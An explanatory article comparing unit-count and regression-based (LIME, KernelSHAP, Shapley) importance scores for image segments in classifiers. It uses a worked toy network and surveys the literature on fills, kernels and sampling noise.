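# Counting-based and regression-based importance scores for image segments

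## What it means to score a segment of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". A segment importance score is a number that expresses how much one region of the picture contributed to the classification. People who build or audit classifiers use these scores to find out, for example, whether a program recognises the dog or only the lawn that dogs tend to stand on. Counting-based methods hide a region and count the internal parts of the program whose values change. Regression-based methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, use only the program's output. They hide regions at random many times and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of visible regions. The two approaches can rank the regions of the same picture differently.

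### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), that makes 150,528 numbers. Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which process the input through a sequence of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous ones. The programmer designs these calculations, and training sets their constants, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to raise the output for the correct class. ImageNet, a standard training collection, holds 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-18, a fairly small network, has 11,689,512 weights, according to the textbook *Introduction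 to Computer Vision* (2026).

A hidden unit is a number that the network computes between input and output. Its value for a given picture is called its activation. A typical unit multiplies the numbers from the preceding layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step, max(x, 0), is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without it or similar steps, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels, and a region's contribution to the output would not depend on the rest of the picture. ReLU makes that dependence possible, which causes most of the difficulty in scoring regions.

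In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small window of the preceding layer, and the same set of weights, called a filter, is applied at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, or feature map, so each hidden unit corresponds to one channel at one position. Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55, or 290,400 numbers. After four more convolutional layers, there are 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.

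Units in early layers respond to simple patterns and those in later layers to complicated ones. According to the review *Deep learning for computational biology*, the first layer usually picks up edges, the second combines edges into corners and angles, deeper units react to parts such as noses and eyes, and the deepest react to whole faces or cars. Nobody programs these detectors by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units of one network, InceptionV1. They found curve detectors in an early layer and, further up, a car detector that takes its input from window detectors at the top of its field and wheel detectors at the bottom. They also found that a unit does not always stand for one nameable object. Some units react to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

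At the end, the network reduces the image to a short list of numbers (512 in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50; *Open Horizons*, 2025) and computes a weighted sum of them for each class. This sum is the class score, or logit. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

The difference between score and probability matters for measuring importance because the same change in score can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose a class has a single rival whose score stays at 0. If the class's own score falls from 8 to 5, its probability falls only from 99.97 to 99.33 per cent. If its score falls another three points, from 5 to 2, the probability falls from 99.33 to 88.08 per cent. The probability also changes when only a rival's score changes. Sarpong and Commey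 (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, therefore take the class score as the quantity to explain.

Vision transformers are now used alongside convolutional networks. They first cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and then repeatedly mix the numbers for each patch with those for all the others. The two designs perform about equally well. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer, against 85.5 per cent for the best convolutional network in its comparison. Both designs have hidden units and class scores in the sense used here.

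### Cutting the picture into segments

Scoring every pixel separately would take a lot of computation and reveal little, since a single pixel rarely means anything. *The Query Channel* (2026) makes the argument about computation precise. Each run of the network on a partly hidden picture supplies a limited amount of information, so a fixed number of runs can determine the importance of only so many pieces. In a test on a photograph of an astronaut, with the face as the known important region, the recovered importance matched the truth well as long as the number of pieces stayed well below half the number of runs.

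The pieces are usually segments, also called superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colour or texture. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) define them as a partition, so every pixel belongs to exactly one segment. One of their example pictures has 72 segments.

The SLIC algorithm, described in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), is a common way to obtain segments. It represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the picture and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in this five-dimensional space. Then it moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Quickshift, the default in LIME, works in a similar space but finds places where pixels are densely packed, so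 the number of segments depends on the picture.

Neither algorithm uses the classifier to choose segments. A segment may hold half an ear and a strip of lawn, and the network may use a pattern that runs across three segments. The scores therefore depend partly on how the image was divided. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) point out that a different segmentation changes the explanation problem itself, because it changes what gets scored. They studied scanned invoices, budgets and forms, found that SLIC and quickshift cut across text blocks and tables, and tried regular grids and boxes around the printed text instead.

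### Hiding a segment

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per segment, with 1 for shown and 0 for hidden. Hiding sounds simple, but a standard network needs a value for every pixel and has no way to register that one is missing. Something has to take the place of the hidden pixels, and this replacement is the fill. For a pixel in a segment with mask entry z, Garreau and Mardaoui write the rule as

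new pixel = z × original pixel + (1 − z) × fill pixel

so that z = 1 keeps the original and z = 0 puts in the fill. A picture with d segments has 2^d possible masks. For 72 segments that is about 4.7 × 10^21, far too many to run.

No fill is neutral. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list the ones in use: zeros, a default colour such as grey, neighbouring pixels extended inwards, blur, and new content from a generative model. They argue that blur does not properly remove anything, since a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. LIME's default fill, the segment's own average colour, has a similar weakness. A patch of even blue sky looks almost the same after filling, and Garreau and Mardaoui warn that such a segment can score near zero even though the network relies on it.

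Strong fills such as black have the opposite problem, because they produce pictures unlike any in the training data. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes. Vision transformers classified the same pictures correctly when the experimenters discarded the hidden patches, which is not possible with convolutional networks. This distortion is called missingness bias, and it occurs when the fill changes the output but the change is attributed to the missing content.

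More realistic fills help, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes them as often complex and liable to introduce artefacts of their own. An inpainting model, which paints a plausible background into the gap, can fail because quickshift tends to leave a thin rim of the object outside the segment, giving the model a cue to what was there. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a photograph of rose hips and widens the hidden area by a few pixels to cover the rim.

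*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chooses among seven fills for each image, including blur, black, white and a shift in hue. A separate model that relates images to words compares each filled image with the original, and the method keeps the fill whose change best matches the concept it is meant to hide. This is sensible, but it makes the score depend on a second network. Whichever fill is used, the score compares the original with one particular altered image, so a different fill can change the ranking.

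### Output movement and internal response

After hiding a segment, we can measure how far the output moved and how many internal parts responded. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), an early classification of such techniques, groups both under methods that modify the input and measure changes in the output or in intermediate layers.

The simplest answer to the first question is the removal drop, the fall in the class score when one segment is hidden and all the others are shown:

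removal drop of a segment = score with everything shown − score with only that segment hidden

A negative drop means that the segment was lowering the class score. The calculation requires running the model once per segment and once on the untouched image. Covert and colleagues contrast this with summaries that in principle need all 2^d masks but in practice use a sample of them. Tokas and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the region that shows a concept, such as a smile, but use probabilities instead of class scores.

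To answer the second question, one compares the activations before and after hiding the segment and counts the units that changed noticeably. This count contains no information about the class, because it includes these units whether their weights towards the class are large, small or negative.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded, at every position, the probability of the correct class (the output) and the total activation of one channel in the top convolutional layer (an internal response). They chose the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. On a picture of a pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both measurements, and the most probable class became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and a ball was still visible. The measurements disagreed on a picture of a car, where the channel responded to the text on the car but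 the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, the channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the disagreement to the classifier's use of many channels at once. Their evidence covers one channel in each of three pictures, so it shows that the measurements can disagree but not how often they do.

### A small example network

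To make the differences between scores easy to calculate, this example uses an invented network with hand-picked weights rather than a trained one. The picture has three segments, A, B and C, and each letter equals 1 when its segment is shown and 0 when it is hidden. The network has six hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight towards the class |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | A | 3 |
| h2 | max(A, B) | 2 |
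| h3 | C | 1 |
| h4 | C | 1 |
| h5 | C | −1 |
| h6 | 1 if B and C are both shown, otherwise 0 | 2 |

These units have counterparts in real networks. The unit h2 is active if either A or B is visible, which a pooling step can compute. Olah and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in InceptionV1, where separate units for dog heads facing left and right feed a unit that responds to both. The unit h6 is active only if B and C are both visible, much as the car detector responds to windows above wheels. A single ReLU unit can compute this as max(B + C − 1, 0). The units h3, h4 and h5 are all active when C is visible, but h5 has a negative weight and cancels one of the other two.

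For values of 0 and 1, max(A, B) equals A + B − AB, and "B and C" equals BC. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up gives

class score = 3A + 2(A + B − AB) + C + C − C + 2BC = 5A + 2B + C − 2AB + 2BC

The network assigns the class when the score is at least 5. A real classifier would pick the class with the highest score, so the threshold stands in for a competing class whose score stays just below 5. Three segments give only eight masks, so one table can list the network's output for every mask.

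| Mask (ABC) | h1 | h2 | h3, h4, h5 (each) | h6 | Class score | Class assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | yes |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | yes |

The full picture scores 8. Hiding A lowers the score to 5, a drop of 3. Hiding B lowers it to 6, a drop of 2, and hiding C lowers it to 5, a drop of 3. Measured by removal drop, A and C tie for most important and B is least important.

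The three drops add up to 8, the full score, only because an omission and a double count happen to cancel. The drops for A and B both leave out the 2 points from h2, since either segment keeps that unit active without the other, and the drops for B and C both include the 2 points from h6. If h6 had a weight of 3, the full score would be 9, but the drops would be 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10.

The drops also use only four of the eight rows. When B is already hidden, hiding A lowers the score from 6 to 1, a drop of 5 instead of 3, because nothing is left to keep h2 active.

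## How LIME and KernelSHAP give each segment a regression weight

The removal drop doesn't measure what a segment contributes when other segments are hidden too. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations; Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) capture this by hiding many segments at once and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs. They differ mainly in how much each mask counts in the fit.

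### The steps of image LIME

LIME divides the picture into d segments. It then draws n masks by tossing a fair coin for each segment in each mask, so a typical mask hides about half of the segments. For each mask, it replaces the hidden segments with the fill, runs the network on the altered picture and records the output. This output is usually the class probability, but the same procedure works with the class score.

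A picture with most of its segments hidden looks little like the original, and LIME gives it less influence. For a mask that shows s of the d segments, the mask weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(s/d))² / (2ν²))

The expression 1 − √(s/d) is the cosine distance between this mask and the mask that shows everything. The whole function is the proximity kernel, and its width ν sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At the default width of 0.25, a mask that shows three quarters of the segments has a weight of 0.87, one that shows half has 0.50, and one that shows a quarter has 0.14.

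LIME then fits the surrogate, a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the mask entries z₁ to z_d. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the regression weights β₁ to β_d that minimise

sum over all masks of π × (network output − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The first part penalises prediction errors, most heavily for masks close to the original. The second part is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and so keeps them from growing large just to fit noise. Finally, LIME sorts the segments by regression weight and highlights the top ones. Garreau and Mardaoui report these default settings for images:

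| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | quickshift |
| Fill | mean colour of the segment |
| Number of masks | 1,000 |
| Chance that a mask shows a given segment | 1/2 |
| Proximity kernel | cosine distance, width 0.25 |
| Ridge penalty λ | 1 |
| Display | usually the five largest positive weights |

The ridge penalty has little effect with these settings, because the error term adds up 1,000 masks and the penalty adds up fewer than about 100 squared coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore leave the penalty out of their analysis.

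### The limit that LIME approaches

Two runs of LIME draw different masks and return different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that this disagreement fades as the number of masks grows, as long as the network's output is bounded. The fitted weights approach a fixed limit, which depends only on the network, the picture, the segmentation, the fill and the kernel width. For segment j the limit is

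β_j = (1/c) × (σ₁ E[πf] + σ₂ E[πz_j f] + σ₃ × sum over the other segments k of E[πz_k f])

Here f is the network's output on a random mask, E is the average over masks, and c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are constants that depend only on d and ν. The proof requires a number of masks that grows with d⁷ and e^(4/ν²), and the second factor alone is about 6 × 10^27 at the default width. Far fewer masks can suffice. On a handwritten digit, with a simple shape detector in place of a network, five runs with 1,000 masks each came close to the predicted limit. The theorem therefore shows what LIME estimates, but its bound is too large to help choose the number of masks in practice.

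The formula depends on the network only through averages of its output, so the limit is linear in the network. If the output is the sum of two functions, each segment's weight is the sum of the weights it would get from the two functions separately. This is useful for class scores, which are weighted sums of hidden units, but it does not apply to probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear.

When the output is a weighted sum of pixel values, a segment's weight in the limit is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its fill value. This limit does not depend on the kernel width.

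Garreau and Mardaoui used integrated gradients to approximate deep networks, which are not linear in the pixels, by a linear function. They computed the network's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel, at 20 points on a straight path between the filled picture and the original. They averaged the derivatives for each pixel, multiplied each average by the pixel's difference from the fill, and added up the results within each segment. Then they compared the top five segments with LIME's, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of segments on both lists by the number on at least one.

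The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On larger photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two random lists would score about 0.05, and an index of 0.43 corresponds to three shared segments out of five. So a straight-line approximation accounts for nearly all of LIME's ranking in the simplest network and about half of it in realistic ones. The approximation needs 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 runs of the network.

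### Uniform masks and average effects

If the kernel is very wide, every mask counts equally. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ then approach 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0, and the limit reduces to

β_j = 2 × (average output with segment j shown − average output over all masks)

Half of all masks show segment j, so this equals the average output with the segment shown minus the average output with it hidden. The regression weight is therefore the segment's average effect over all combinations of the other segments, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value.

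On a typical photograph, the default kernel width of 0.25 comes close to uniform weighting. Quickshift produced 60 segments on average in Garreau and Mardaoui's test pictures. With 60 segments, nearly all random masks show between 22 and 38 of them, and the kernel gives those masks weights between 0.29 and 0.72. The weighting raises the average share of visible segments only from 50 to about 51 per cent. LIME therefore fits its regression mostly to pictures with about half their segments hidden, even though the "L" in its name stands for "local". On ImageNet pictures, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the distance between LIME's altered pictures and the original was about 0.7 times the original's distance from an all-black picture.

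The example network shows how the averaging works. Its class score is 5A + 2B + C − 2AB + 2BC, and each segment has four possible contexts:

| Segment | Effect with both others hidden | Effect with one other shown | Effect with both others shown | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 (with B), 5 (with C) | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 (with A), 4 (with C) | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 (with A), 3 (with B) | 3 | 2 |

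A linear regression that weights all eight masks equally gives the same numbers, with the formula 4A + 2B + 2C and an intercept of 0. Segment A now ranks first and B ties with C, whereas by removal drop A tied with C and B came last. C's removal drop includes all of the 2 points that require both B and C, while its regression weight includes only half of them.

The fitted formula gives the exact score for four masks and is off by one point for the other four. The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared differences between the eight scores and their mean add up to 52. R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that the formula reproduces, is therefore 1 − 4/52, or about 0.92.

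Because of linearity, the same weights can be calculated one hidden unit at a time. Unit h1 contributes 3 to A. Unit h2, which is active if either A or B is visible, has a weight of 2 and contributes 1 to each. The three units that respond to C contribute a total of 1 to C. Unit h6 is active only if both B and C are visible, and its 2 points are split equally between them. These contributions again add up to 4 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C.

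### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear formula but drops the ridge penalty and uses a different kernel. A mask that shows s of d segments gets the weight

k(s) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s segments. The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so their weights are infinite and the fitted formula has to match the network exactly on both. In practice, as Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, explain, a large constant such as one million serves instead. With ten segments, a mask that shows one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and a mask that shows five gets 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours pictures that resemble the original, while this one treats nearly blank pictures and nearly complete ones alike.

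The purpose of the odd-looking formula is to make the regression weights equal to the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the segments are the players. Suppose they appear in the picture one after another, in random order. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it appears:

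φ_j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (output with S and j shown − output with S shown)

The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in S come before j. Shapley values add up to the output for the full picture minus the output for the fully hidden one. A segment that never changes the output gets zero, and two segments with identical effects get equal values. Shapley values are also linear in the network, and they are the only scores with all four properties.

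Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that a weighted regression yields Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee brought the result to machine learning. Van Batenburg argues that their proof has gaps and gives a complete one in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). The thesis also contains a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that the equal treatment of identical segments follows from another of their assumptions. This error does not affect the Shapley values.

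In the example network, A comes first in two of the six possible orders, adding 5 each time, and last in two, adding 3 each time. In the remaining two it comes second, adding 3 after B and 5 after C. Its average contribution across the six orders is 4. The same calculation gives 2 for both B and C, so the Shapley values equal the uniform averages.

### Where the two kinds of weight differ

The two methods agree because the example network has no interactions among more than two segments. A term such as 2BC affects B's score only when C is already visible. C is visible in half of all masks and precedes B in half of all orders, so both methods give B half of the term.

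With a term that needs three segments, such as ABC, the other two are both visible in only a quarter of the masks, but A comes last of the three in a third of the orders. The uniform average therefore gives each segment a quarter of the term and the Shapley value gives it a third. The gap widens with the number of segments in the term:

| Segments in the term | Share per segment, uniform masks | Share per segment, Shapley kernel |
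|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Choosing uniform masks or the Shapley kernel can reverse a ranking. For an image with four segments and a class score of 12ABC + 3.5D, uniform masks give A, B and C a weight of 3 each and D a weight of 3.5, so D ranks first. The Shapley kernel gives A, B and C a weight of 4 each and D the same 3.5, so D ranks last. The uniform weights add up to 12.5 and the Shapley values to 15.5, the full score.

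Garreau and Mardaoui derived the uniform shares for a detector that responds only when every pixel of a shape is bright enough. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over p segments, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) at a large kernel width. With the Shapley kernel, each would get 1/p. A sliver of the shape in a neighbouring segment therefore halves the weight of the segment that holds the rest. Both methods give the sliver's segment the same weight as the main segment, since hiding either one switches the detector off.

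### Estimating Shapley values from few masks

Like LIME, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks. It first draws the number of visible segments, s, with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), and then picks s of the d segments at random. The original version weights each distinct mask by how often it was drawn. These counts vary by chance, which adds noise. Olsen and Jullum replaced the counts with fixed weights and needed 5 to 50 per cent fewer evaluations for the same accuracy, though they tested on tabular data rather than images.

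Paired sampling is a more powerful technique that uses each mask together with its complement, which shows exactly the segments the mask hides. In the example network, suppose KernelSHAP has the two end points and the masks 100 and 010. The fit then gives A, B and C the incorrect weights 5, 2 and 1. Adding the complements 011 and 101 corrects the weights to 4, 2 and 2, even though two of the eight masks are still unused.

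Researchers had known for years that pairing helps, but Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues gave the first general explanation in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). They split the network's output into an odd part, which is half the difference between the output for a mask and the output for its complement, and an even part, which is half their sum. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, because the even part is the same for a mask and its complement and cancels out over all orders. Paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression, so the even part no longer affects the estimates.

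In the example network, the odd part is 4A + 2B + 2C − 4, which is linear, so all of the linear formula's error is in the even part. The same is true of any network whose interactions involve at most two segments, and for such networks a paired sample of moderate size recovers the Shapley values exactly.

Interactions of three or more segments still cause errors. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of mask entries, such as z₁z₂ or z₁z₂z₃, to the regression and then divides each product's coefficient equally among its segments. The example network's score is already a polynomial, so A gets 5 plus half of −2. With enough masks, the method converges to the exact Shapley values whichever products it includes. *PolySHAP* also proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates as a paired fit with all two-segment products, so adding only those products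 doesn't improve the paired estimates.

The benefit starts with three-segment products, whose number grows quickly with the number of segments. One image test in Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison used a ResNet-18 with 14 segments, which form 364 possible triples. A photograph with 60 segments has 34,220, more than the largest test's limit of 20,000 masks. The fit needs at least as many masks as terms, so for a typical LIME segmentation it can include only a small selection of the triples.

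OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on their result, makes that selection automatically. It expresses the output in terms of products of mask entries, coded as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, so that products of an odd number of entries are odd functions and the rest are even. It discards the even products, uses an ensemble of decision trees to find the odd ones that matter most, and runs the regression on those. In a test on a vision transformer with 16 square patches and 1,705 runs of the network, its mean squared error was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a variant of KernelSHAP that draws all mask sizes equally often and 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ for PolySHAP with triples. A tree-based competitor, RegressionMSR, did slightly better at 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight test problems, most of which were tabular or synthetic. The evidence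 for these newer estimators on images comes from pictures cut into 16 or fewer pieces, where the exact values can still be computed.

### Sampling noise

When time is limited, LIME's random masks can produce different explanations from one run to the next. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, used LIME to explain why InceptionV3 classified a photograph as a Bernese mountain dog. LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of masks, and a 20-second limit allowed only about 100. Three runs with 100 masks each highlighted noticeably different segments.

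Their remedy is to combine the fit with prior knowledge about which segments matter. The prior can come from explanations of similar pictures, from another explanation method such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, or from tests of the network. In the simplest case, with a single segment and a constant mask weight w, the new estimate is

(p × prior estimate + q × fitted estimate) / (p + q), with q = α × w × number of masks that show the segment

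The number p represents confidence in the prior, and α measures how closely the network's outputs follow a straight line. The prior dominates when there are few masks, but the fit takes over as more are added. Setting the prior estimate to zero is equivalent to LIME's ridge penalty. Since the prior does not depend on the random masks or the kernel, it makes the result less sensitive to both. But a strong and mistaken prior would produce the same wrong ranking every time, so Zhao and colleagues also tested fidelity to the network and report better results than LIME.

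Another approach tests whether the order of the estimates is reliable, without changing the estimates themselves. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, treat each score as an estimate with a known margin of error and check whether the gaps between the top scores and the rest are too large to be due to chance. Their algorithms keep drawing samples until the top K features pass this test, so that the reported set is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. In a tabular example with census data, ordinary SHAP and LIME returned different top-five lists from run to run, and the new algorithms made the lists much more stable. The method assumes that the scores are independent, which is not quite true of KernelSHAP because it computes all scores from the same masks. The guarantee also covers only sampling error, so it applies to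 the ranking that unlimited sampling would produce with the same segments, fill and kernel.

### Kernel width

More masks do not help with the choice of kernel, because each width has its own limit. With a very wide kernel the regression weight is the average effect. With a very narrow one, only the full picture and the pictures with one hidden segment have any real influence. A linear formula can match all of those exactly, and the regression weight becomes the removal drop. For the example network, a fit to all eight masks with LIME's kernel and no ridge penalty gives:

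| Kernel width | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| very wide | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

C ties with A or with B, depending on the kernel width. With 60 segments the default width is near the wide end, as calculated above, but the more a user narrows the kernel, the more the coefficients measure something different. Zhao and colleagues know of no effective method for choosing the width, and say that people try several and see whether the explanations make sense. That practice favours explanations that agree with what the user already believes. The choice can do more damage in the tabular version of LIME, where Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that a poor width can make an important variable's coefficient vanish, even when the model is linear.

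Tan and colleagues blame the kernel for LIME's instability on images too, but they analyse exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden segments, rather than the cosine version. At σ = 0.25, hiding a single segment reduces the mask weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding 10 of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The error term then almost disappears, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks all regression weights towards zero. In their tests on ImageNet pictures, LIME's top-20 lists from different random seeds had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, and R-squared was close to zero. Under the cosine kernel, a mask that hides half the segments still has a weight of 0.50, so vanishing mask weights cannot explain unstable results from software that uses the cosine default.

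GLIME, the remedy Tan and colleagues propose, builds the kernel into how it samples masks. Every mask has equal weight in the regression, but each segment is visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), so masks close to the original image are drawn more often. As the number of masks grows, the segment weights converge to the same values as LIME's with that kernel. Tan and colleagues prove that far fewer masks are enough, and they report stable rankings with 200 to 400 masks.

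The gain is plausible at moderate widths. At σ = 1 the formula hides each segment 27 per cent of the time, and at σ = 0.5 about 2 per cent. But at σ = 0.25 it hides a segment about once in nine million draws, so 400 masks would almost certainly all show the complete picture, and stable rankings would give no information about the segments. A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture and hides nothing. Its scores do not depend on a fill, but they measure the response to small disturbances, not the effect of removing a segment.

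### How well the linear formula fits

Even with unlimited masks, a linear formula cannot reproduce a network's output when segments interact. For a detector that needs k segments at once, the best linear fit to all masks has an R-squared of k/(2^k − 1), which is 0.67 for two segments, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four. The regression weights still equal the average effects exactly, even when R-squared is low. A low R-squared means that a segment's effect depends heavily on what else is visible, and the average does not show this dependence.

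LIME's surrogate fits trained image networks only moderately well. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) applied LIME to networks that predict how authentic people find a picture. It used up to 150 SLIC segments and 1,200 masks per picture, showed each segment with a probability of 0.7, and filled the hidden segments with the picture's mean colour. The surrogate's average R-squared was about 0.43 for ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3, and 0.56 and 0.60 for two VGG networks. Yet when the researchers retrained a network's final layers ten times, its LIME maps typically correlated at about 0.85, so a surrogate can give repeatable maps while leaving about half of the variance in the network's output unexplained.

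Re Depaolini and Hasson also combined 60 trained models into an ensemble, for which LIME's R-squared rose to between 0.6 and 0.7. The LIME maps still correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by covering small squares of the picture one at a time, and they concluded that LIME was not a usable substitute. Part of the gap may arise because covering one square at a time measures something like a removal drop, while LIME measures an average over many hidden segments. The two maps would therefore differ even if both were free of error.

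A single R-squared can also hide where the errors are. Burger (2026) tested this in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* on an artificial problem with two variables, using 50 points near the boundary between two classes. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the model's was 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point being explained, where the surrogate should be most useful. In a second experiment, on 250 cases of tabular census data, changing the sampling method shifted LIME's coefficients without a comparable change in the fit on new samples. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a model about equally well but weight its inputs differently, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

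## How to count the hidden units that a segment influences

LIME and KernelSHAP fit their weights to the network's output and ignore the numbers inside it. A unit count uses those numbers directly. One run on the full picture gives the activations in a chosen layer, and a second run with segment i hidden gives the activations to compare them with:

unit count of segment i = number of units with |activation with everything shown − activation with segment i hidden| > t

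The threshold t sets how much a hidden unit's activation must change for the unit to be counted. In the example network every activation is 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same result. Hiding A switches off h1 but not h2, which B keeps active, so A's count is 1. Hiding B switches off only h6, so B's count is also 1. Hiding C switches off h3, h4, h5 and h6, so C's count is 4. C's count is four times A's, although the regression gave A twice the weight of C.

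In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered part of each picture with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which they moved in steps of 3 pixels. This gave about 5,000 altered copies of each picture, and for each copy they recorded how much a channel's activation changed. They summarised these changes for each channel, because they wanted to know which part of a picture it responds to. A unit count uses the same kind of data but summarises it for each region.

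No published method is known to rank segments by the count alone. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods that hide parts of the input. All of them score a prediction or a loss, although Covert and colleagues note that the same procedure could explain a hidden layer. The count appears mostly as a component or simplification of other methods, so it has no standard settings, and several seemingly minor choices can change the ranking.

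### The layer

A unit's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. Its theoretical width follows from the network's design. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the actual width, which is the width of the region where their patches changed the unit's activation. The table gives both widths for a network they trained to recognise places such as bedrooms and art galleries.

| Layer | Hidden units | Theoretical field (pixels) | Actual field (pixels) |
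|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 69,984 | 19 | 18 |
| Second pooling layer | 43,264 | 67 | 37 |
| Third convolutional layer | 64,896 | 99 | 52 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 64,896 | 131 | 60 |
| Last pooling layer | 9,216 | 195 | 72 |

In an early layer, hiding a segment changes only the units close to it, and the count mostly reflects how much edge and texture the segment contains, so a busy hedge can score higher than a smooth face. Units in the last pooling layer respond more often to objects and parts of scenes, so a count there is more relevant to the classification. The two fully connected layers that follow have 4,096 units each, and every unit in them can respond to the whole picture.

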